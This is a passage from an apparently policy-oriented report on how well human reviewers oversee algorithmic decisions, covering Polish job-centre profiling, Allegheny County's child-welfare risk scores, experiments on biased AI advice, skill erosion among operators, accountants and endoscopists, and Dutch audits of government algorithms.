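Clerks changed fewer than 1 per cent of profiles, but the job centres do not seem to have thought the profiles were nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of the centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The low override rate also limits how many errors the clerks could have corrected. If the program put even 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, the clerks corrected fewer than a fifth of the mistakes.

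AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

The statistics may miss some of what clerks did. A clerk who wanted to change someone's profile could have picked a different answer from the list, and the program would have recorded no override. (The FOMC could have steered a policy rule in the same way.) AlgorithmWatch mentions that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. Practice also varied widely between offices. In many areas the computer's profile was effectively final, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

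Unemployed people could do little to alert a clerk to a mistake, because the law gave them no right to learn how the program worked or to challenge its result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, eventually obtained the scoring rules and published them, which helped some people understand their profile and others manipulate it. The program ended in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system used.

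### Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better with a system that was sometimes demonstrably wrong. The screeners answer the county's hotline for suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20.

Two statistical models produce the score from records such as the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts and behavioural health services. One estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the chance of another call about the child. The screener sees the highest result for any child in the family. If the placement score is 18 or more, the program labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener can decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

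For a time, the program calculated some scores from wrong data. Database queries returned zeros instead of the real values, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from correct data and compared them with the scores shown on the screen. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law.

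When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners ordered an investigation in almost 60 per cent of cases where the score should have been higher, and in around 30 per cent of the others. The social workers who investigated the families largely agreed with the screeners. They opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

The screeners had more trouble with scores that were too high. They ordered an investigation in 66 per cent of the cases that the program labelled mandatory and in 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, a modest difference in the right direction. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for overestimates.

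These results are encouraging, but the study counts a score as "wrong" only when it differs from what the same model would have produced with correct data. A model can also misjudge a family when all the data are correct, and the study does not test whether screeners notice that.

The screeners may not have realised that a score was wrong. A screener who read the family's file and ignored the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. But the screeners did not ignore the program altogether, since the investigation rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58 per cent before the program was introduced to 71 per cent afterwards.

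Screeners also seem to have corrected one case after another without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found it if the screen had shown the data behind each score. An office that only counts good overrides may miss what those overrides have in common.

### Time, information and blame

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success: they had the call itself and could look up the correct records, they had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study examined past decisions, so it cannot separate these explanations.

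The comparison with Poland helps a little. The Polish clerks also had information, since they interviewed each unemployed person themselves, but they lacked the time to use it. This fits earlier psychological research, cited in *Computer Says No* (2021), which found that automation bias falls when operators have less to keep in mind at once.

The same paper cites evidence that people examine decisions more thoroughly when they feel accountable for them. The clerks in Poland were also afraid of being held to account, but they seem to have feared blame for departing from the profile, which made accepting it the safest choice. An Allegheny screener who wrongly dismisses a call may leave a child in danger whatever the score was, so the screener probably has a reason to get the decision right. Screeners dismissed a third of the "mandatory" cases even though each dismissal needed a supervisor's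 approval. A supervisor who examines ten overrides a month could reduce the bias toward accepting the machine's output by also examining ten cases in which the reviewer agreed with it.

The Polish and Allegheny cases are not a controlled comparison. The Polish figure measures how often clerks intervened, while the Allegheny study measures what screeners did when they saw a wrong score. Poland has no equivalent set of known errors.

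The kind of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, such as pilots working out what is wrong with an aircraft. Predictions about people more often produce algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes. A pilot can in principle find out whether an engine has failed, but nobody can know during a phone call what will happen to a child next year. A reviewer will therefore see even a good model fail regularly, and may trust it less than it deserves.

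### Reviewers who ignore the advice and still absorb its bias

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, shows that frequently disagreeing with a system does not protect against its bias. In the summer of 2023 the researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose people to hire or lend to. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the method.

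The applicants were 528 real people. A few months earlier, they had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had played a game in which they received a loan and could repay as much of it as they liked. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned more if an applicant they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if an applicant they chose had repaid more.

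The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to choose without AI, 477 to receive advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. Those who received advice knew which kind of AI it came from. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

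The professionals who worked alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Those who used the fair AI no longer favoured women. Those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women, and Italian applicants also did worse. The warning and the explanations did not prevent this, and participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

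Yet they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two steps better than for the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Instead, they earned no more than the participants without AI.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times. On their own, they pick the woman 520 times. With an AI that always recommends the man, they pick the woman 480 times. They reject the AI's advice in 48% of cases, but women still get 40 fewer jobs.

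The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. On the second, participants' stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the generic AI added its own bias without strengthening theirs.

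Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why people in a real company might do little to resist a discriminatory system. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands trust machines more than human experts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. This is evidence against people deferring more to machines than to experts, but participants could have trusted both too much.

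In a further experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they did not find this pattern. They ran this test shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

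Reviewers can also be good at catching errors in one direction and poor at catching them in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland, where people had miscalculated the recommended sentences for convicted offenders. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. The Allegheny screeners were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. An overall catch rate of 30 per cent could mean that reviewers catch 60 per cent of one kind of error and none of another that is just as common.

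### From twelve choices to years of routine work

Experiments such as the Joint Research Centre's are good at showing which way advice pushes people. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so the generic AI almost certainly caused the shift against women.

Experiments are a poor guide to how often reviewers would follow a system at work. Participants in the European experiment went against the better grade almost half the time, while Polish clerks accepted the computer's profile in more than 99 per cent of cases. The tasks differed, and so did the conditions. The recruiters in the experiment made 12 choices for an average of €6, with no queue of people waiting and no supervisor who might later question their decisions.

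Experiments also tend to include more errors than routine work does, because researchers have to show participants several mistakes to measure anything in half an hour. In an office, a system might be wrong in one case out of 200. A reviewer who handles 40 cases a day would then see about one error a week, after correctly agreeing with the system some 200 times. Someone who finds four errors out of ten in a laboratory might find far fewer in that job.

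Even a short period of checking can discourage reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check how an AI had marked students' work at a German university. They told the experts that examination rules required a human check. The experts had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, 41 in each of two exercises, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

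In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, many participants tried to check every answer the AI had graded, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for places where the AI tended to give undeserved points, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some also favoured tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Choosing these might help reviewers keep going, but the tedious ones could contain just as many mistakes. The researchers were studying how people experience the work, so the workshops are better evidence on motivation than on how many errors reviewers catch.

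The Allegheny study avoids most of these problems because the calls were real, and researchers could not ethically have shown screeners false scores on purpose. But its data end in December 2017, only 17 months after the program was introduced, so all the screeners had recently worked without it or had colleagues who had. Neither this study nor an hour-long experiment can measure skill loss, so neither can show whether people hired later would do as well.

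### Remedies and their costs

The evidence that explaining a system's output helps reviewers check it is disappointing. The European recruiters and bankers also had explanations. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they received an explanation of the algorithm and used it over several rounds. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment whose participants could not identify and improve incorrect advice. The two accounts may well describe the same experiment, so it is safer to count them as one result.

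One reason may be that most explanations describe how a program used its data without showing whether the data were accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct.

For some faults, displaying the inputs could work better. If the screen had shown "previous reports: 0" for a family that the screener knew had five, screeners might have noticed the Allegheny fault within days. De-Arteaga and colleagues note the risk that screeners would trust the summary and stop opening the original records, which had protected them from the fault.

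Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) lists designs of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions, among attempts to reduce over-reliance by prompting people to reflect. Recording a judgement first gives reviewers something to compare the output with, and makes it harder to accept a recommendation without reading the file. It may be less effective if that judgement is too general. Participants in the European experiment had to state which characteristics they valued before they saw any advice, but did not have to choose between each pair of applicants beforehand, and the generic AI still influenced them.

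The main drawback is the extra time. If judging a case from scratch takes ten minutes and checking a recommendation takes two, then 10,000 cases take about 1,670 hours instead of 330, and the office loses most of the time it hoped to save. Applying the method to a random 5 per cent of cases would take only 83 hours. That would not improve the review of the other 95 per cent, but it would show how often reviewers' judgements differ from the machine's recommendations, and a senior colleague could then work out which were right.

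An office can also test its reviewers by adding invented cases, each containing a known error, to their ordinary work. Suppose it adds 50 to 5,000 real cases and the reviewers catch 20 of the planted errors. The test adds only 1 per cent to their work, and the office can estimate that they catch 40 per cent of such errors. The estimate is rough, since with only 50 planted cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. The office also has to make sure that no invented case leads to a real letter or payment, and reviewers may resent the test if managers use it to punish them.

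Planted errors might keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, but they test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Planted arithmetic errors, for example, would not have revealed that Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful.

Walter wants public bodies and companies to use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the specific case. This is a sensible standard for relying on reviewers to make a system safe, but a weaker argument for removing reviewers who fall short. An office could instead give them more time or stop using the system, and the law may require a human reviewer anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from Allegheny, arguing that technical faults are always possible and that designers should strengthen people's ability to correct them.

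To meet Walter's standard, the office would also need to test reviewers on decisions it knows the system got right, as well as on planted errors. In the example at the start of this section, reviewers who catch 40 per cent of the system's errors still do more harm than good if they override more than about 2.1 per cent of its correct decisions. Measuring a rate that low takes many correct decisions. The office would expect only one wrong override in 50, which could easily be chance, but about 20 in 1,000, which is enough for a rough estimate. One experienced person spending ten minutes on each case would need about a month to establish the right answer in 1,000 cases.

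## How staff lose the skill to check a system

To test its reviewers, an office needs someone who can work out the right answer without the system. Allegheny County still had such people in 2017, when its risk score was new. An office that has used a system for fifteen years may have none left. Skill loss is hard to study because it can take years and the system usually keeps producing good work in the meantime. Most of the evidence comes from industrial plants, an accounting firm and endoscopy clinics, and very little from central banks.

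### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and an operator stood by in case it failed. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the computer and take over when something goes wrong. Because that seldom happens, the operator hardly ever runs the process by hand. Unused skills get worse, so even an experienced operator may no longer be proficient after years of watching. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because the process is behaving strangely by then.

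Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In plants without automation, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A forecaster who has read a model's output for five years and then has to forecast without it would be rusty in the methods and have little sense of which of this quarter's figures were odd.

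Watching the computer is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for rejecting one. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

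Studies of operators support this argument, but it does not rest on a measurement of how fast skills fade. Bainbridge reported a concern that the people monitoring the first automated plants were relying on skills they had learned under manual control, which their successors would not have. If so, we should expect automation to go well for years before anyone sees the problem.

### An accounting firm that had to relearn its own work

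*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe, with nearly 1,000 employees, where accountants were struggling with a task that software had done for them for seven years. The researchers, who had set out to ask about automation in general, interviewed 13 people at the firm and three outside it between 2016 and 2020.

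The task was accounting for fixed assets such as machines and buildings, which a company writes off differently in its accounts and in its tax return. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts it writes off €10,000 a year, but for tax it writes off a quarter of the remaining value, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years it has written off €23,750 more for tax than in its accounts, and an accountant has to track this difference for every asset the client owns.

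From 2008 the firm's software calculated the write-offs and produced finished tax reports. In 2015 managers decided to replace it with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the gap between the two sets of write-offs. One accountant said they had not really known that the old software did this, or that it needed doing. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's supplier to trace the figures. When the head of the unit asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant said they came from the software's report.

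The firm had taken precautions. The software could display the reasoning behind its calculations, and one accountant, the "key user", took outside courses and taught the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled tuning out during the internal training because the software already had everything worked out. Another answered the tax agency's questions by pasting in the software's suggested answers. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, and the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

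Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with two self-reinforcing loops, one in the individual and one in the firm. An accountant can make a tedious task easier by practising until it becomes quick, or by leaving it to software. Using the software helps immediately, but the accountant then practises less and forgets more, so the task becomes harder to do by hand and the software even more attractive. In the firm, managers see no reason to insist on training because the software saves time and prevents errors, so the accountants practise still less.

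Neither loop produces a warning while the software works. In this case, the software also removed an earlier source of warnings. Before 2008, frequent errors and unclear entries led to regular exchanges with the tax agency, from which accountants could learn what they had misunderstood. The software's reports were so accurate that these exchanges almost stopped. The firm did not test its accountants' knowledge either. One accountant recalled that "there was no danger" because the software worked.

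The study covers only one firm, relies largely on people's memories, and did not test anyone's skill. Two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived, so they may never have learned the finer points. The effect on oversight is the same, but these staff would need teaching rather than a refresher. Some of the disruption would also have affected a fully skilled team, because the new system did less, but that does not explain why an accountant could not say where a number came from.

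The firm may also have come out ahead, if the time it saved over seven years was worth a painful period of relearning. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that its accounting manager still considered the automated software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The accountants studied the law and the old software's manual, reconstructed its calculations from old client files, and worked through example cases in workshops. Managers made training compulsory this time. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, so the loss was at least partly reversible. But the firm could call on consultants, and its clients waited. A central bank that loses a forecasting system during a crisis may have no consultants to call on, and the people who rely on its forecasts may not be able to wait.

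### Whether doctors got worse after using AI

Medical research comes closer to measuring this loss of skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

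*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for almost 28 years on average.

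Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the patients and the workload changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

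The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also saw the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a clinic with an unusually high rate in one three-month period tends to have a lower one in the next. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed that winter.

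A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed doctors for longer. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The Polish study used a different measure, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

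| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. The less experienced ones appear to have improved, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. After allowing for differences between doctors, the first and last phases were almost the same. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent is still within the margin of error. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues also did not randomise the order of the phases, so other changes over the years could have hidden an effect.

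In the Polish study, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although AI raised the detection rate by about eight points in earlier randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because doctors who had got used to AI were doing worse without it. A simpler explanation is that something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference between the examinations with AI and those before its introduction was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

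Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked one Japanese hospital for three years after it had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 colonoscopies, they found no decline in detection in the examinations without AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part, and those who had started with high detection rates kept improving. This study was not randomised either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and called it an early signal. That seems about right, though the Norwegian and Japanese results weaken the signal.

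The clinics and the accounting firm may differ because the two kinds of automation leave people with different amounts of practice. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at the screen throughout the examination, whereas the accountants had stopped doing the calculations. If skill depends on practice, as Bainbridge argued, a system that adds a second opinion should do less damage than one that takes over the work. An inflation forecast that staff compare with their own is more like the doctors' AI, while a finished briefing is more like the accountants' software.

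### What central banks know about their own staff

In February 2025 the ECB's staff committee asked employees how much of their working time AI could save in the coming years. Bowles reports in *AI at the ECB and the need to strengthen internal critical thinking* that the 1,600 who replied estimated 15 per cent on average. That is six hours in a 40-hour week. Bowles wants the bank to share these gains with its staff and to protect their "cognitive capacity". Whether the time saved threatens their skills depends on which tasks AI takes over. Economists probably lose no skill when they stop formatting tables, but they may lose some if they stop reading the interviews behind a summary.

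In the BIS paper *Artificial intelligence and human capital*, Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues (2025) distinguish "AI copilots", which help staff with their existing work, from "AI agents", which take over specific tasks and can replace human roles. They write that central banks already use copilots and that agents could transform their work over the next decade, with human oversight still essential. They recommend retraining staff and hiring new talent. But retraining staff to use agents is not the same as maintaining their ability to do the agents' tasks themselves, which by Bainbridge's reasoning becomes harder as the agents take over more.

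Five master's students at the London School of Economics explored future skills with a small group of Bank of England staff. Their article, *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, is mainly about new recruits. Junior analysts learn to judge other people's work by writing first drafts and simple code and by cleaning data, which are also the tasks AI does best. A draft that is 90 per cent right can look finished, and an analyst who stops there misses the part of the work that trains judgement. A young ECB economist who only corrects the AI's summaries of company interviews will write up the interviews faster, but may take longer to learn what to listen for.

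The students also compared central banks, regulators and other public bodies. They found that these institutions put much effort into teaching staff to use AI safely, but few appeared to monitor whether staff were losing existing skills. They based this conclusion on the comparison and on published research, not on measurements at the Bank of England.

None of these three sources shows that central bank staff have lost skill. The ECB survey recorded how much time staff expected to save, Bell and colleagues set out scenarios, and the students gave a warning. The upkeep of the Bank of England's COMPASS model was neglected because staff lacked time rather than ability, so that case is not evidence of lost skill either. The warnings are plausible, particularly for people who join after a system is introduced. But the absence of reported decline is not reassuring if few institutions check for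 it.

### Which skills oversight still needs

Some lost skills are not worth saving, such as extracting square roots by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of joined-up handwriting and changing gears manually, and point out that keeping up obsolete skills takes time from learning useful ones. They consider the loss unacceptable when people remain accountable for work but do not understand it well enough to respond if the automation fails.

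By that test, staff usually don't need to keep the skill of calculating by hand. An officer needed to know the law to see what was wrong with Robodebt, but didn't need to be able to do the division by hand. Similarly, the accountants did not have to calculate every write-off themselves, but they had to know that there was a gap between accounts and tax and that someone had to record it.

To check a model that grows 500 decision trees, a central bank forecaster needs to be able to make a rough estimate independently, know where the data come from and what they leave out, and notice when the economy has moved outside the conditions covered by the model's training data. The forecaster does not need to be able to grow the trees by hand. Somebody also has to be able to produce a usable forecast by a slower method if the model is unavailable.

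It is less clear whether people can keep these checking skills after they stop doing the work. A building inspector who has not laid a brick for 20 years may still judge walls well, but inspectors see many walls and find out which ones crack. People who approve forecasts see only a few results a year, long after the decision. Bainbridge held that such knowledge comes only from use and feedback, which suggests that approving forecasts is not enough to maintain it. The colonoscopy studies cannot settle this, because they measured how well doctors find polyps themselves, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes.

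Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, dispute another reply, that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while people using an agent have to authorise a long series of actions that they can barely follow. They even claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The contrast with search engines is good, but the evidence for lasting damage is weaker. It includes users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity while people were using a language model, which does not by itself show that they lose the skill afterwards.

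*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper by researchers at the bank Santander, proposes a formula for deciding which roles should stay with people. It scores each role's risk of losing expert knowledge, with 40 per cent of the score based on how hard the knowledge is to write down, 30 per cent on how hard it would be to recover, and 30 per cent on how much errors matter. A role that scores 0.70 or more out of 1 stays with a person. The researchers set the weights by their own judgement, not from any measured loss of skill.

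The protocol's examples show how much its decisions depend on the threshold. A senior role that calls for expert judgement, and in which errors have a high impact, has a risk score of only about 0.56. If the risk rises by 0.03 a year, as assumed, the score would reach 0.71 after five years. If the role passed the other tests, the protocol would approve automation now and require a new assessment in five years, when the people who knew the work might have left. The protocol also cancels its warning about a heavily automated process if regulation requires a person somewhere in it, though a legal requirement does not keep that person competent.

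### Keeping skills and measuring them

The most direct remedy is for staff to keep doing some of the work without the system. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. None of the colonoscopy studies was designed to test this, but two come close. The Japanese hospital had no AI in half of its rooms, and detection without AI did not decline over three years. In the Polish clinics, 47 per cent of examinations after AI was introduced were also done without it, but detection fell. Regular unaided work is therefore a sensible precaution, though the evidence for it is mixed. AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better results in the later colonoscopies of doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

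Forecasters can guard against over-reliance on a model by writing down their own projection before opening the model's. This also gives them practice in the slower method that the bank would need if the model failed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but did not test, rotating people between versions of a task with and without AI, partly to prevent fatigue. Relying on one person is risky, as the accounting firm's case shows, because most of its knowledge was in one person who left. But moving people between jobs also has drawbacks, as turnover among the Bank of England's forecasters showed. A team could instead keep its members and have them take turns doing the work by hand.

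Simulators let people practise handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Bainbridge noted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so the training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. A central bank could take away the model for a day and ask staff to forecast from raw data. Disguised figures from another country would be a fairer exercise than a replay of autumn 2021, because everyone remembers what inflation did after that.

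An institution cannot tell whether staff have kept their skills just by having them practise. Asking staff is unreliable because people can stay confident while their ability declines, as the LSE students warn and as happened with the accountants. The students suggest that whole teams review their skills together. This may expose gaps that individuals miss, but it relies on discussion rather than testing.

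Mitchell and colleagues list signs that software could record automatically. A reviewer may be losing concentration if review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if the reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Such records are easy to collect, but they measure attention more than ability. They are also a form of surveillance, and staff who know they are being timed can leave a case open longer without reading it. Planted errors test ability more directly. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. An office can reduce that risk by telling reviewers beforehand that some cases are tests and showing them afterwards which ones.

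Testing staff periodically without the system is the clearest way to measure loss of skill, but it takes many cases. To have a good chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28 to 22 per cent, researchers need roughly 800 examinations in each period. To detect a drop in its reviewers' accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent, an office would need about 300 test cases in each round, or 15 each for 20 reviewers. An office could manage that once a year. The results would show whether the group had declined, but not which reviewers had.

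A central bank cannot measure its forecasters this way, because four projections a year make only 80 in two decades. It would have to test parts of the job that staff can repeat, such as finding an error in a dataset, explaining why two models disagree or rebuilding a published estimate from its sources. It should run the first tests before it introduces the new system. If it starts later, it can still find out how good its staff are, but it won't know whether they were better before the system arrived.

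## What auditors found in government algorithms

Outside audits matter because an office that tests its own reviewers can keep a bad result to itself. Auditors in the Netherlands, Ontario and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) have inspected the algorithms and AI tools that public bodies use. They found many weak controls, but they rarely tested the systems' outputs themselves.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

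The benefits department of the Dutch tax authority pays families a childcare allowance. In April 2013 it began using a risk model to choose which benefit applications its caseworkers should check by hand. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the country's supreme audit institution, described the process in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The department selected the applications with the highest risk of errors, up to the number its available staff could check. If caseworkers had time for 100 files, they got the 100 with the highest scores.

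When the Dutch tax authority's model selected a file, the caseworker could tell that the file had scored high, but not which characteristic had raised the score. Nationality was one of the model's inputs, and the Dutch privacy regulator ruled that using it was discriminatory. A caseworker who did not know that nationality had raised a score could not discount its effect. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

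The Dutch tax authority penalised tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, on mere suspicion of fraud, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The article's main example is Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance back to 2008. But the authority only began using its model in 2013, so the model cannot have selected her, and officials did some of the harm without it. The accounting firm PwC found internal messages in which tax staff judged the risk of fraud by people's nationality and appearance.

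A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms had played a key part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The department had stopped using the model in July 2020 because it broke data protection law. Parliament passed a motion calling on the government to stop using discriminatory algorithms, but there was no standard way to identify them.

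### How the Court of Audit tested nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit drew up an audit framework for *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and applied it to nine algorithms a year later. It chose algorithms from different areas of government that strongly affected people or businesses and that it thought most likely to have problems. They also had to be in use, so the Court dropped the childcare model it had originally selected. Because the Court deliberately looked for risky cases, its results cannot show what share of all government algorithms are badly run.

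The framework covers five areas:

- governance, such as who is responsible for the algorithm and how often they reassess its risks
- the model and its data, including checks for bias
- privacy
- IT controls, such as who can change the code
- ethics, which the Court assessed through the other four

The auditors asked each organisation to explain and document how it dealt with every risk in the framework. At least two auditors then rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and judged how much risk remained. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk unless something else made up for it. The organisations could respond and send more documents before the ratings became final. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of twelve main points.

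| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Fines collection agency | Matches number plates to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be wrong | Passed | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores businesses' applications for pandemic support | Failed | IT controls |
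| Benefits department | Helps decide claims for housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide claims for state pensions | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias checks, no privacy assessment, unnecessary data, IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed | Poor agreements with the outside developer, IT controls |
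| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Poor agreements with the outside developer, no privacy assessment, IT controls |

None of the six organisations that failed could show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This is dangerous, since someone with access to the pension algorithm's code might be able to change who gets a pension. But it is an old problem in government IT, as the Court acknowledged, and a different one from discrimination. The total of six failures out of nine includes both problems.

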